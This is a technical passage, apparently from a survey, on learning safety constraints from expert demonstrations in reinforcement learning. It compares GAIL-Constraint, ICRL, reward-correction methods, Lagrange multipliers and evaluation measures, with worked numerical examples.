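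A finite penalty can still be enough to prevent avoidable failures. In *Safe Value Functions*, Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021) study agents that receive a fixed penalty p when they reach a failure state, in environments without randomness. They prove that if p is above some threshold, every optimal policy avoids failure wherever it is avoidable and earns as much reward as any safe policy can. They assume that once failure is inevitable, it happens within a fixed number of steps.

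The threshold depends on how much reward the unsafe behaviour offers and how long failure takes. A penalty that comes 100 steps after the fatal choice is multiplied by γ^100. To have the same effect as an immediate penalty, it must be 2.7 times as large with γ = 0.99, and about 38,000 times as large with γ = 0.9. Such delays should affect GAIL-Constraint less, because a competent expert also avoids states from which failure is inevitable, so the discriminator can penalise the agent when it enters them as well as when it crashes.

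Above the threshold, a larger penalty does no harm in theory. Massiani and colleagues warn that in practice it can discourage exploration and cause numerical problems. Liu and colleagues attribute poor driving in their highway tests to penalties added to the reward.

The formula also depends on the units of the reward. Switching from dollars to cents multiplies every reward by 100 but leaves ln ζ unchanged, so a penalty that outweighed a gain of 4 is then far too small for a gain of 400. Anyone who uses r + ln ζ has to scale r, or weight ln ζ, according to how much reward the agent could gain by violating the constraint.

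The penalty needed to rule out a path can change after training. In an example from Liu and colleagues' survey, the shortest path has a reward of 10 and the second-shortest has a reward of 9, but the expert takes the second. A penalty of 1.5 on the shortest path, which corresponds to ζ = 0.22 on one pair, reduces its value to 8.5 and explains the expert's choice. If the second path's reward later drops to 8, the agent takes the shortest path, which a true constraint would still rule out. The demonstrations show only that the penalty was at least 1, not whether it will be large enough in other settings.

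A fixed penalty also cannot easily express a soft constraint. In an example from Massiani and colleagues, a risky action would increase the agent's reward, and the risk budget allows the agent to take it with probability 0.1. The agent always takes the risk if the penalty is below 10 and never takes it if the penalty is above 10. At exactly 10, all probabilities are equally good, so no penalty makes 0.1 the only best choice.

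### Two routes in two rounds

A small example shows how the penalty changes during training. A short route has three state-action pairs and a total reward of 10. A long route has five pairs and a total reward of 6. The expert always takes the long route. Rewards are undiscounted, and ζ cannot fall below 0.01.

An agent trained on the nominal reward alone takes the short route. In round one, then, the discriminator receives long-route pairs from the expert and short-route pairs from the agent. The two sets have nothing in common, so ζ falls to its floor of 0.01 on the short route and rises to nearly 1 on the long one. With the penalties, the routes are worth:

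- Short route: 10 + 3 ln 0.01 = 10 − 13.8 = −3.8
- Long route: 6 + 5 ln 1 = 6

The agent switches to the long route. The demonstrations have imposed a constraint that nobody wrote down.

In round two, the agent's new pairs are the same as the expert's. The discriminator can no longer tell them apart, so ζ tends to 0.5 on the long route, which is now worth

6 + 5 ln 0.5 = 6 − 3.5 = 2.5

The short route is still worth −3.8 if ζ there is still 0.01. But neither the expert nor the agent takes that route now, so the new data contain nothing about it. It becomes the better choice again once ζ rises above about 0.08, because 10 + 3 ln ζ then exceeds 2.5.

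In a real run, the agent changes gradually. The next table assumes the discriminator is always optimal for the agent's current mixture of routes.

| Share of agent's trips by the long route | ζ on the long route | Value of the long route | ζ above which the short route wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 6.0 | 0.26 |
| 50% | 0.67 | 4.0 | 0.13 |
| 90% | 0.53 | 2.8 | 0.09 |
| 100% | 0.50 | 2.5 | 0.08 |

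The margin of safety shrinks as the imitation improves. At first, the agent prefers the short route only if ζ there rises from 0.01 to 0.26. By the end, a rise to 0.08 is enough.

The example suggests that the method penalises permitted behaviour and that nothing in the data keeps the prohibition in place. Both weaknesses are inferences from the formula and this arithmetic, not experimental findings, though some published observations on related methods support them.

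### A penalty for permitted behaviour

Once the agent imitates the expert, the discriminator outputs 0.5 and the agent loses 0.69 per step for doing exactly what the expert did. An output of 0.5 means that the expert and the agent are equally likely to have produced the behaviour, not that the behaviour is doubtful. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) stresses that the log-odds of GAIL's optimal discriminator are not a reward. They also do not measure whether a behaviour is permitted.

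Constraint researchers usually interpret the permission function more ambitiously. In a driving example from Subramanian and colleagues, it is the fraction of people who would judge an action safe. By that definition, an output of 0.5 on the long route would mean that only half of people judge the expert's own choice safe. Liu and colleagues describe GACL's ζ as assigning 1 to pairs that satisfy the constraint and 0 to pairs that violate it. In the long-route example, this is true in round one, when the agent breaks the rule on every trip, but not in round two, when the agent never breaks it.

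Other methods that compare expert and agent data have a similar problem. Gaurav and colleagues explain that where the two sets overlap, their algorithm pushes the constraint value of the same states up and down at once, which slows learning. Liu and colleagues write in their survey that such conflicts in maximum-likelihood training can also make the classifier label safe states as unsafe.

A uniform penalty of 0.69 per step is harmless in episodes of fixed length, but the safe route is often longer. If the expert's route has fifteen pairs instead of five and still gives a reward of 6, its total at ζ = 0.5 is 6 − 10.4 = −4.4, which is less than the −3.8 for the short forbidden route with the full penalty. The agent goes back to the forbidden route even though ζ there is still 0.01. In the next round, ζ on the long route rises towards 1 again, the agent returns to it, and the cycle can repeat.

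Adding 0.69 to the reward at every step would cancel the penalty for a perfect imitator. It would also turn the penalty into a bonus wherever ζ is above 0.5, which would again give the agent an incentive to prolong episodes, as GAIL's positive rewards do.

### Why the prohibition can fade

As in ordinary GAIL, an agent that avoids a route stops supplying training data about it, so ζ on the short route then depends on the network's other updates. The same weights determine the network's output on both routes, so training that lowers ζ on the long route from 1 to 0.5 may also change ζ on the short one. Weight decay pulls scores towards 0, and therefore ζ towards 0.5. The rise in ζ from 0.01 to 0.08 corresponds to a rise in the score from −4.6 to −2.4, so the agent can switch to the short route before the network has lost everything it learned about that route.

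If ζ on the short route drifted back to 0.5, that route would be worth 7.9 and the long one 2.5, as they were before training, when the discriminator output about 0.5 everywhere. The agent would then take the short route until further training lowered ζ there again. In a simulator this would only use more computing time, but outside one the agent would meet the lion each time it happened.

Gaurav and colleagues observed something similar in their method, which also learns a constraint by comparing the agent with the expert. It normally uses a mixture of all the policies trained so far. Using only the latest policy made the method prone to diverge or cycle, most visibly in one of their grid worlds, but made almost no difference on one of the pole-balancing tasks.

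GAIL-Constraint can use the same remedy by keeping the agent's old experience in a replay buffer. If half the agent's trips in the buffer come from round one and half from round two, the discriminator's best output is still 0 on the short route and is 0.67 on the long route. The long route is then worth 4.0 instead of 2.5, so the buffer keeps the short route prohibited and reduces the penalty on the permitted one. The benefit lasts only while the old violations stay in the buffer, and a buffer that discards its oldest entries first will remove them before anything else.

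### The probability of each trajectory

An agent that receives an entropy bonus does not always take the best trajectory, but takes better ones more often. For GAIL-Constraint, a simple formula gives the probabilities. Write R(τ) for the total nominal reward of a trajectory τ, and ζ(τ) for the product of ζ over its state-action pairs. A sum of logarithms is the logarithm of a product, so the trajectory's total reward is R(τ) + ln ζ(τ). In a deterministic environment, with no discounting and an entropy weight of 1, the best policy produces each trajectory with probability

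P(τ) = e^R(τ) × ζ(τ) / Z

where Z is the sum of e^R(τ) × ζ(τ) over all possible trajectories. The proof adapts a lemma that Anwar and colleagues prove for rewards in general. Take any policy, and let π(τ) be the probability that it produces τ. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between π and P is the average of ln π(τ) − ln P(τ) over the policy's own trajectories. Substituting the formula for P gives

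KL(π, P) = −E[R(τ) + ln ζ(τ)] − H(π) + ln Z

Here H(π) is the entropy of the whole trajectory. Since ln Z is constant, the policy that maximizes expected reward plus entropy also minimizes the divergence from P. The divergence reaches its minimum, 0, when π equals P.

In the example, an agent trained on the nominal reward alone takes the short route on 98% of trips, because e^10 is about 55 times e^6. The penalties of round one multiply the short route's weight by 0.01³, or one in a million, and the agent then takes it on about one trip in 18,000. In round two, penalties on permitted behaviour multiply the long route's weight by 0.5⁵, or 1/32. Even if ζ on the short route has stayed at its floor, the agent now takes that route on about one trip in 570, so violations become 32 times as frequent.

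If every ζ is exactly 0 or 1, the formula gives forbidden trajectories a probability of zero and leaves the relative odds of the others unchanged. Anwar and colleagues start from this model of a constrained expert, so their method and GAIL-Constraint aim at the same kind of policy. However, they choose ζ to make the demonstrations as probable as possible under the formula, while GAIL-Constraint trains it to distinguish the expert from the agent.

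The formula describes an ideal case more than the published experiments. With an entropy weight of w, the term e^R(τ) × ζ(τ) is raised to the power 1/w, so a small weight makes the agent choose the best trajectory almost every time. Anwar and colleagues set the weight to 0, and Gaurav and colleagues set it to 0.01.

The environment must also be deterministic, as Anwar and colleagues acknowledge for their own method. Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, shows that reinforcement learning with an entropy bonus is equivalent to exact probabilistic inference only when the dynamics are deterministic. When outcomes are random, the agent can choose only its actions, but the formula treats the outcomes as choices too. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that exact inference then assumes transitions more favourable than the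 real ones, and so produces risk-seeking policies.

That is the worst kind of error for a safety constraint, because it makes risky actions look better than they are. For example, a gamble might give a reward of 10 if a bridge is clear and break an absolute rule if it is not, with equal chances. The formula gives the gamble a weight of ½ × e^10 + ½ × 0, the same as a certain reward of 9.3. The 50% chance of breaking the rule lowers its value by only 0.69, so the gamble still looks better than a safe route with a reward of 6. An agent that maximises the expected value of r + ln ζ would refuse the gamble, because a 50% chance of minus infinity makes the expected value minus infinity. But if every available action carried some risk, every policy would have an expected return of minus infinity, and the agent could not rank a small risk above a large one. A real network gives finite penalties,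 so the agent can still rank the risks.

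## Other ways to fit the constraint

GAIL-Constraint fits ζ by training a classifier to tell the expert from the agent, and imposes ζ by adding ln ζ to the agent's reward. A designer can make these two choices separately. Anwar and colleagues tested another baseline that changes only how it imposes ζ. It trains a binary classifier with the same cross-entropy loss, but treats 1 − ζ as a cost and requires the agent to keep its total cost within a small budget. Their own method, inverse constrained reinforcement learning (ICRL), also uses a budget but fits ζ by *maximum likelihood*, choosing the constraint under which the demonstrations are most probable.

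### Searching for the fewest constraints

Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, developed the likelihood approach for environments small enough to list every state and action. They assume the expert produces each allowed trajectory with probability proportional to e^R(τ), where R(τ) is the total nominal reward. Adding a constraint rules out some trajectories and makes the remaining ones more likely. The constraint that makes the demonstrations most likely is therefore the one that removes the most probability without ruling out any demonstration.

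The earlier example has a short route with a reward of 10 and a long route with a reward of 6. This version adds a detour with a reward of 1. The expert always takes the long route.

| Forbidden routes | Probability of the long route |
|---|---|
| None | 0.018 |
| Short | 0.993 |
| Short and detour | 1 |

Forbidding the short route explains the demonstrations nearly completely. Forbidding the detour as well makes them slightly more probable, and the likelihood is highest when everything the expert didn't do is forbidden, which would be useless as a constraint. Scobee and Sastry therefore add constraints one at a time, each on a single state, action or feature of the environment, and always pick the one that removes the most remaining probability. They stop when the next constraint would reduce the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the demonstrations and the model by less than a threshold,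 usually 0.1. Here the ban on the short route reduces it by 4.0 and the ban on the detour by only 0.007, so the search stops after one constraint. Scobee and Sastry prove that this greedy search always removes at least 63% of the probability that the best set of constraints of the same size would remove.

The detour may be as dangerous as the short route, but the expert had no reason to take it even if it was safe. Something similar happened in Scobee and Sastry's grid world, where the goal lay to the right of the start. From 100 demonstrations, the search recovered most of the true constraints but missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left, a move that an agent heading for the goal would hardly ever make. The omission causes harm only if someone combines the learned constraints with a reward that favors that move.

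They also recorded 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle on the floor, and learned the nominal reward from walks across the same floor without the obstacle. The search detected the obstacle but missed some of its cells and marked three free cells as forbidden. The method requires every demonstration to be free of violations, because a single walk through a cell keeps that cell permitted.

### The same idea with a neural network

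Nobody can list every state of a robot whose joint angles vary continuously. Anwar and colleagues replace the list with the network ζ, and use ζ(τ), the product of ζ over a trajectory's state-action pairs, as a graded measure of whether the trajectory is allowed. The average log-likelihood of the demonstrations is then

L = E_expert[R(τ) + ln ζ(τ)] − ln Z

where Z is the sum of e^R(τ) × ζ(τ) over all trajectories. To improve ζ, they differentiate L with respect to the network's weights. The reward drops out because it doesn't depend on those weights. The derivative of ln Z is the average of ∇ ln ζ(τ) over the trajectories that an agent would produce under the current constraint. This gives

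∇L = E_expert[∇ ln ζ(τ)] − E_agent[∇ ln ζ(τ)]

Each update raises ζ where the expert goes and lowers it where the agent goes.

A network with limited data could still learn to forbid whatever it hasn't seen the expert do. Anwar and colleagues therefore subtract δ|1 − ζ(τ)| from the objective for every trajectory, whether the expert's or the agent's, with δ below 1. This regulariser pushes ζ towards 1, so the network forbids something only if that helps explain the demonstrations. It serves the same purpose as Scobee and Sastry's stopping threshold. Because ζ(τ) is a product, the penalty can be large on long trajectories even when ζ is close to 1 for every pair. For example, 100 pairs with ζ = 0.99 each give a product of only 0.37.

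In principle, every change to ζ requires a newly trained agent, which takes a long time. Anwar and colleagues reuse trajectories from an older agent and correct for their age with *importance weights*. The reward cancels out of the correction, leaving a simple weight for each pair:

weight = ζ_new(s,a) / ζ_old(s,a)

If ζ for some pair has fallen from 0.8 to 0.2 since the agent last trained, that pair gets a quarter of its original weight, because a newly trained agent would visit it less. This correction becomes unreliable as ζ moves away from its old values. The program therefore stops updating ζ once the estimated divergence between the old and new agents passes a limit, then trains the agent again. On HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, the method needed both the weights and the early stopping to work well.

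Anwar and colleagues' stopping rule uses 2 ln E[w] as an upper bound on the divergence of the new agent from the old one, where w is the product of the weights along a trajectory and E averages over the old agent's trajectories. This formula is worth checking before implementing the rule, because it is negative whenever E[w] is below 1, and a divergence can't be negative. Under their model, the divergence is exactly ln E[w] − E[ln w], which can be estimated from the same trajectories.

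This derivation assumes a deterministic environment, as does the formula for GAIL-Constraint's trajectories. The survey by Liu and colleagues lists later methods that handle random outcomes with *causal entropy*, which measures only the randomness in the agent's choices.

### How the two gradients differ

GAIL's loss and the likelihood both raise ζ on the expert's pairs and lower it on the agent's, but writing their gradients in the same form shows how the two objectives differ. This comparison is newly derived from the published formulas and is not backed by an experiment.

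GAIL maximises E_expert[ln ζ] + E_agent[ln(1 − ζ)]. The gradient of ln(1 − ζ) is −∇ζ/(1 − ζ), and ∇ζ equals ζ∇ ln ζ. The two gradients are therefore

Likelihood: E_expert[∇ ln ζ] − E_agent[∇ ln ζ]

GAIL: E_expert[∇ ln ζ] − E_agent[ζ/(1 − ζ) × ∇ ln ζ]

The expert's terms are identical, but GAIL multiplies the agent's term by ζ/(1 − ζ), which is 0.01 when ζ is 0.01, 1 when ζ is 0.5, and 99 when ζ is 0.99.

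When the agent matches the expert, both averages are taken over the same pairs. The likelihood gradient is then zero for any ζ, so the data no longer determine ζ on those pairs. Only the regulariser still changes ζ, and it can raise it all the way to 1. In GAIL, the gradient is zero only at ζ = 0.5, where the multiplier is 1, and it moves any other ζ back towards 0.5.

On the long route, the likelihood method can remove the penalty for permitted behaviour, whereas GAIL-Constraint leaves a penalty of 0.69 per pair. If both methods added ln ζ to the reward, the long route would be worth 6 under the likelihood method and 2.5 under GAIL-Constraint. The short route would win again only if its ζ rose above 0.26 under the likelihood method, or above 0.08 under GAIL-Constraint. GAIL-Constraint's remaining penalty is consistent with Anwar and colleagues' finding that its ζ forbade too much when they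 reused it on other robots.

The losses also respond differently when the agent's visits don't match the expert's. Suppose the expert visits a state-action pair twice as often as the agent, and the agent doesn't change. GAIL settles at ζ = 2/3, which reflects the ratio. The likelihood keeps pushing ζ towards 1, and would push ζ towards 0 if the agent visited the pair more often than the expert. That is closer to what a permission function should do, since an action isn't partly forbidden just because the agent takes it less often than the expert.

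The likelihood is slow to correct a forbidden pair when the network wrongly gives it a high ζ. In terms of the network's score z, ∇ ln ζ equals (1 − ζ)∇z, so an agent's visit lowers the score with strength 1 − ζ under the likelihood and ζ under GAIL. If ζ is 0.99, GAIL corrects the score 99 times as fast. The regulariser makes the problem worse because it pushes ζ up. The likelihood also doesn't stop a learned prohibition from weakening, and a regulariser that raises ζ on the long route can raise it on the short one too.

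### Keeping the expert within a budget

ICRL learns hard constraints. To learn soft ones, Gaurav and colleagues drop both the classifier and the likelihood, and work directly with total costs. Their procedure keeps a list of every policy it has trained and alternates between two steps:

1. Find the policy that earns the most reward while keeping its expected cost within a fixed budget, and add it to the list.
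2. Change the cost function to make the cheapest policy on the list as expensive as possible, while keeping the expert's expected cost within the budget.

A policy that outperforms the expert by breaking an unknown rule soon exceeds the budget, so the next round has to produce a different policy. The second step explicitly keeps the expert within the budget, a protection that GAIL-Constraint lacks.

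Gaurav and colleagues prove that this procedure ends with a policy that behaves like the expert. They assume that there are finitely many policies, that rewards are never negative, and that no other policy earns exactly as much as the expert. The proof uses a cost proportional to the reward, scaled so that the expert's total equals the budget. With a budget of 1, the long route would cost 1 and the short route about 1.67. Any policy that earns more than the expert exceeds the budget, so the agent has to imitate the expert, but this cost doesn't identify anything dangerous. The theorem therefore guarantees the right behaviour in the training environment but not the right constraint. For the same reason, the method would mistake a merely clumsy expert for a constrained one. Gaurav and colleagues expect that, given poor demonstrations, their method will learn constraints that make those demonstrations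 optimal.

The practical version loses the guarantee. It raises the average cost of a mixture of all past policies instead of singling out the lowest-cost policy. Some of those past policies resemble the expert, so it also trains a separate model to recognise expert-like pairs and gives less weight to trajectories that contain many of them, though this reweighting helped only slightly.

The budget must also be chosen. In theory the choice makes no difference, because doubling both the cost and the budget leaves the constraint unchanged. But Gaurav and colleagues' network has a sigmoid output, which can't exceed 1, so its costs can't always scale with the budget. When they raised the budget from 0.99 to 2.99 and 5.99 in two grid worlds, the network assigned high costs to more states. A larger budget allows the expert's own states to have a cost.

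### Learning how sure to be

These methods all return a single ζ, although a handful of demonstrations usually fits many. A place may be missing from the demonstrations because it was forbidden or because the recording was short. In their benchmark paper, Liu and colleagues train a network to output a probability distribution over ζ for each state-action pair. They use the *Beta distribution*, which covers the numbers from 0 to 1 and has two parameters that behave roughly like counts of evidence for and against permission. Beta(2, 2) and Beta(20, 20) both have a mean of 0.5, but their standard deviations are 0.22 and 0.08.

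Their method, variational inverse constrained reinforcement learning, maximises the expected log-likelihood of the demonstrations minus the divergence between the learned distribution and a *prior*, the distribution assumed before seeing any data. The divergence term replaces Anwar and colleagues' regulariser and also discourages unjustified certainty.

Subramanian and colleagues object that methods of this kind still reduce the distribution to its mean before the agent uses it. The mean says little about how many demonstrations support it, and the true constraint may well be stricter. They let the user choose a confidence level instead. At 90%, the program uses the value of ζ that the true one exceeds with 90% probability, according to the learned distribution. Some examples:

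| Distribution | Mean ζ | ζ at 90% confidence | Cost, 1 − ζ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(8, 2) | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.37 |
| Beta(80, 20) | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

Ten times as much evidence doesn't change the mean, but it permits a looser constraint at the same confidence. To produce these evidence counts, the network compares a trajectory with each demonstration and adds up how strongly each comparison supports or opposes the trajectory.

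This also gives a test for having too few demonstrations. The user sets a minimum reward for the agent. If the agent can't reach it under the constraint, the user collects more demonstrations, which should allow the program to relax the constraint. A shortage of data therefore makes the agent more cautious, which is a sensible default for safety.

The 90% confidence is only as reliable as the learned distribution. A network produces the counts, and its training objective measures how well the constraint explains the demonstrations, but not whether the stated confidence is accurate. A designer could test that confidence on a known constraint by hiding it from the network, having the network learn it repeatedly from new demonstrations, and counting how often the learned constraint is strict enough.

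### Three ways to impose the constraint

Whichever way a designer fits ζ, the agent's training must still enforce the constraint. The simplest option is to add ln ζ to the reward, but this trades reward against penalty at a fixed rate, regardless of the reward's units.

A *Lagrange multiplier* adjusts the rate automatically. The agent maximises

J(π) − λ(J^c(π) − α)

where J^c(π) is its expected cost and α the budget. The multiplier λ works as a price on violations. After each round, the program raises λ if the agent exceeded the budget and lowers it, though never below 0, if the agent stayed within it.

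Suppose the short route has a reward of 10 and a cost of 1, the long route has a reward of 6 and no cost, and the budget is 0.1. The ideal policy takes the short route on one trip in ten and earns 6.4 on average. After each round, the program adds the agent's cost minus 0.1 to λ:

- At λ = 0 the agent always takes the short route, so λ rises by 0.9 per round.
- When λ reaches 4.5, the short route is worth only 5.5. The agent switches to the long route, and λ falls by 0.1 per round.
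- When λ drops to 3.9, the short route is worth 6.1. The agent takes it for one round, and λ jumps back to 4.8.

From then on the cycle repeats every ten rounds. The average over the rounds meets the budget exactly, but each policy violates the constraint on either every trip or none, so the result depends on when training stops. An entropy bonus can fix this. With an entropy weight of 1, λ settles at 6.2 and the agent takes the short route on exactly one trip in ten.

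The multiplier adjusts to the scale of the rewards, so if all rewards were 100 times larger, λ would rise to about 400 instead of 4. Liu and colleagues note in their survey that, with the best multiplier, the penalized problem has the same optimal value as the original constrained one. But a large multiplier magnifies errors in ζ. The table shows the penalty on one state-action pair.

| ζ | −ln ζ | λ(1 − ζ), λ = 5 | λ(1 − ζ), λ = 50 |
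|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 2.5 | 25 |
| 0.01 | 4.61 | 4.95 | 49.5 |

The multiplier's penalty on permitted behaviour grows whenever the agent is over budget, whereas the −ln ζ penalty does not, so this method depends on ζ being very close to 1 for permitted behaviour. Anwar and colleagues set the budget slightly above 0 because a sigmoid never outputs exactly 1, so no policy could meet a budget of exactly 0.

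The plain binary classifier may have done much worse than both ICRL and GAIL-Constraint in the experiments because its ζ tends to 0.5 when it trains against an agent that imitates well. The expert's own behaviour then has a constraint cost of 0.5 per pair, so no useful policy can meet a budget near 0, and the multiplier λ keeps rising. GAIL-Constraint has a similar ζ but loses only 0.69 of reward per pair. The loss used to train ζ and the method of imposing the constraint are separate choices, but some combinations fail. A multiplier needs a ζ that gives permitted behaviour a cost near 0, which the regularised likelihood can produce but cross-entropy can't.

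Gaurav and colleagues use a third approach, the *penalty method*, because Lagrange multipliers tend to oscillate. If the agent's cost exceeds the budget, the program changes the policy to reduce the cost until it is within the budget. It then takes a step towards higher reward, and repeats. An agent that takes the short route on 30% of trips would drop to 10%, rise slightly above that as it seeks reward, and drop again. No multiplier has to build up or decay, so the swings are about as large as one reward step. That step can still take the policy over the budget, so the method satisfies the constraint only approximately.

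Gaurav and colleagues' evidence for oscillation comes from fitting the cost function, not from training the agent. When they used a multiplier to keep the expert within the budget in one grid world, the multiplier swung up and down, and the share of demonstrations that satisfied the learned constraint started high and then declined. The final constraint was noisy but reasonable. To train agents on simulated robots, they switched to a multiplier method because a fast implementation was available. Their results are a good reason to avoid multipliers when fitting a cost, but a weaker reason to avoid them when imposing that cost on an agent.

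### Whether the extra machinery is needed

ICRL nests three problems: choose a cost function, find the multiplier for it, and train an agent under both. *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth, 2024) argues that the multiplier is unnecessary. A multiplier matters when someone has fixed the cost function in advance. If the program is learning the cost anyway, it can learn a cost of 4 directly instead of a cost of 1 and a multiplier of 4. The paper proves that the versions with and without the multiplier are equivalent as long as every positive multiple of an allowed cost function is also allowed. Removing the multiplier leaves ordinary inverse reinforcement learning with part of the reward already known.

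A cost of 1 − ζ can't be scaled up freely, because it can't exceed 1. GAIL-Constraint's penalty, −ln ζ, can be, because multiplying it by λ is the same as raising ζ to the power λ, which is still between 0 and 1. But the cross-entropy loss ties ζ to the ratio of the expert's visits to the agent's, so training can't freely adjust the penalty's scale to fit the constraint.

Hugessen and colleagues instead train a cost c by lowering its average on the expert's pairs and raising it on the agent's. The agent maximises r − c. Their full version makes three further changes:

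- **A penalty on the expert's costs.** The loss includes the average of c² over the demonstrations, which pulls the cost of permitted behaviour towards 0. A soft lower limit discourages negative costs.
- **Separate critics.** A critic is a network that predicts future totals. One critic predicts the reward, which never changes, and another predicts the cost, which changes throughout training.
- **Resets.** The program periodically reinitialises the last layer of the cost critic, because networks that train for a long time on changing targets become slow to adapt.

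When the agent matches the expert, the two averages cancel for any c and only the squared penalty remains. This penalty pushes c to zero on permitted behaviour, as the regulariser does under the likelihood.

They compared this with ICRL and GAIL-Constraint on five simulated robot tasks, most of which forbid part of the track, with five training runs per task. They measured the reward an agent collects before its first violation and the share of episodes with any violation, and summarised each measure in four ways, such as the mean and the median. The full version collected significantly more reward than ICRL on all four summaries and violated the constraint in significantly fewer episodes on three. It also beat GAIL-Constraint on nearly all of the summaries. The basic version, without the three changes, still violated the constraint less often than ICRL. The penalty on the expert's costs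 brought the largest improvement, while separate critics and resets helped only in combination.

Results were similar with flawed demonstrations. On HalfCheetah, Hugessen and colleagues used data in which 20%, 50% or 80% of the expert's trajectories broke the constraint. GAIL-Constraint collected no reward before its first violation at any of these levels. The full version and ICRL both kept violations near zero. The full version earned more reward than ICRL, but the difference was statistically significant only at 20%.

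These experiments don't show that the multiplier held ICRL back. Hugessen and colleagues trained their agents with soft actor-critic, an off-policy algorithm, while the ICRL and GAIL-Constraint agents used an on-policy one. When they tried ICRL with soft actor-critic, none of six settings worked consistently. Their results varied a lot between runs, and on two of the five tasks the uncertainty was too large to separate the methods. They conclude only that ordinary inverse reinforcement learning can compete with ICRL. It still has a practical advantage, since they had to tune only one learning rate.

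### Corrections and constraints in a new environment

Yue, Wang and colleagues (2025) replied with a theoretical comparison in *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They call the simpler approach *inverse reward correction*, because it learns a term to add to the known reward, and they agree that it is easier to train. For environments with finitely many states and actions, their upper bound on the number of samples it needs is smaller than the one for ICRL by a factor of 1/(1 − γ)², which is 100 at γ = 0.9 and 10,000 at γ = 0.99.

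The difference arises because ICRL must infer whether a constraint explains why the expert avoided an action. An action that would have earned more than the expert's choice must be forbidden, but no constraint is needed to explain why the expert avoided one that would have earned less. Telling these cases apart requires an estimate of what each untried action would have earned, whereas a reward correction only has to make the expert's choice optimal. Both figures are upper bounds, so they don't prove that ICRL needs that many more samples in practice. They also assume that the program samples every state and action equally. *Provably Efficient Exploration in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Yue, Li and Liu, 2025) proposes two strategies that improve on equal sampling by choosing where to sample. One targets the errors that make the estimated costs most uncertain, and the other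 explores only around policies that could plausibly be optimal.

The reply's main objection is that a correction, like any fixed penalty, can be large enough in training but too small once the rewards change in a new environment. A cost with a budget would still rule out the forbidden route, because the multiplier would rise until the agent complied. Yue and colleagues prove that changes in the reward or the dynamics can cancel a correction, whereas a transferred cost keeps the agent safe in the critical regions that the old and new environments share.

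Hugessen and colleagues had claimed the opposite, that their approach loses nothing in transfer. The two groups disagree partly because they assume different uses of the learned function. Hugessen and colleagues would carry c over as a cost and find a new multiplier for it, which restores the protection, whereas Yue and colleagues analyse a correction that stays fixed. Yue and colleagues' definition also allows positive corrections. A bonus of 5 for the long route would explain the expert's behaviour just as well as a penalty on the short one, but no multiplier can turn that bonus into a prohibition.

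Someone who wants to reuse what a simpler method has learned should therefore keep the learned term separate from the reward, restrict it to penalties, and fit a new multiplier in each environment. The term must also be almost exactly zero on permitted behaviour, because the new multiplier will magnify any nonzero value. GAIL-Constraint's ζ doesn't meet this requirement, since it ends up near 0.5 on permitted behaviour.

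## Testing whether the learned constraint is right

GAIL-Constraint's weaknesses follow from its formula, but only experiments can show how much they matter. Researchers have run several comparisons, and their conclusions depend on what they measured. A low violation rate alone is poor evidence that an agent has learned the right constraint, because a robot that stands still breaks no rules.

### What each measure misses

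Researchers define the *violation rate* in two ways. Anwar and colleagues divide the number of violations by the number of time steps. The benchmark by Liu and colleagues reports the share of episodes with any violation. An agent that breaks a rule once in every 1,000-step episode has a rate of 0.1% per step and 100% per episode. The rate per episode matters more if a single violation could be fatal.

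The *feasible reward* is what an agent collects before its first violation. It can be low because the agent broke the rule early or because it was too cautious to do the task, like a robot that stands still, so it should be read alongside the violation rate. Both measures also depend on the algorithm that trains the agent. Liu and colleagues warn that even when a learned constraint matches the true one, an agent trained with a Lagrange multiplier may not obey it consistently.

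Gaurav and colleagues compare the learned constraint with the true one by averaging the squared difference between their costs at evenly spaced points. This requires knowing the true constraint, and it penalizes forbidding a safe place and permitting a deadly one equally. On a 7-by-7 grid, a constraint that is perfect except for permitting the lion's square has an error of 1/49, or about 0.02, which matches the lowest error in their comparison. For comparison, a network that outputs 0.5 everywhere has an error of 0.25 if every true cost is 0 or 1.

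Another test is to measure the Wasserstein distance between the agent's visits and the expert's. This doesn't require knowing the true constraint, but a small distance doesn't show that the learned constraint is right. An agent can imitate the expert well under a wrong constraint, such as one whose cost is proportional to the reward.

The most demanding test is *transfer*, in which researchers freeze the learned constraint and train a new agent under it, with a different body, task or environment layout. Reuse is one of the main reasons to learn a constraint, because anyone who only wants the original behaviour can keep the original policy.

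### Equal in training, too strict in transfer

Anwar and colleagues ran the first comparison. In one of their tasks, the agent should drive clockwise round a rectangular track on a grid. It earns 3 points each time it enters a tile with a golden dollar. An agent trained on this reward alone moves on and off a single dollar tile and earns more than the expert, who drives round the track. The other two tasks used HalfCheetah and the four-legged Ant, which are rewarded for the distance they cover. Both robots can move backwards more easily than forwards, so the researchers barred them from positions with x below −3.

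GAIL-Constraint and ICRL both reached the expert's level on all three tasks. They differed when Anwar and colleagues reused the constraint from Ant on two new robots: a simple point robot rewarded for circling the origin at a distance of 10 units, and Ant with two legs disabled. For the point robot, they had to retrain the constraint on Ant's x and y coordinates alone, because Ant and the point robot have nothing else in common.

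Both new robots reached the expert's level under ICRL's constraint. Under GAIL-Constraint's, they never broke the rule, but the constraint also forbade so much safe behavior that they got less reward than an agent trained to ignore the rule. They did worse even though the test environment limited that agent's reward by ending each episode at the first violation.

But the transfer test also changed how the constraint was imposed. GAIL-Constraint adds ln ζ to the reward in training, whereas in the transfer test Anwar and colleagues imposed every method's ζ through a Lagrange multiplier with a budget near zero. Permitted behaviour with a ζ near 0.5 can't meet such a budget, which would also explain why the plain binary classifier failed in the same way. The result is good evidence that GAIL-Constraint's ζ makes a bad cost function, but it doesn't show how the new robots would have done with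 r + ln ζ.

### Good imitation with a poor constraint

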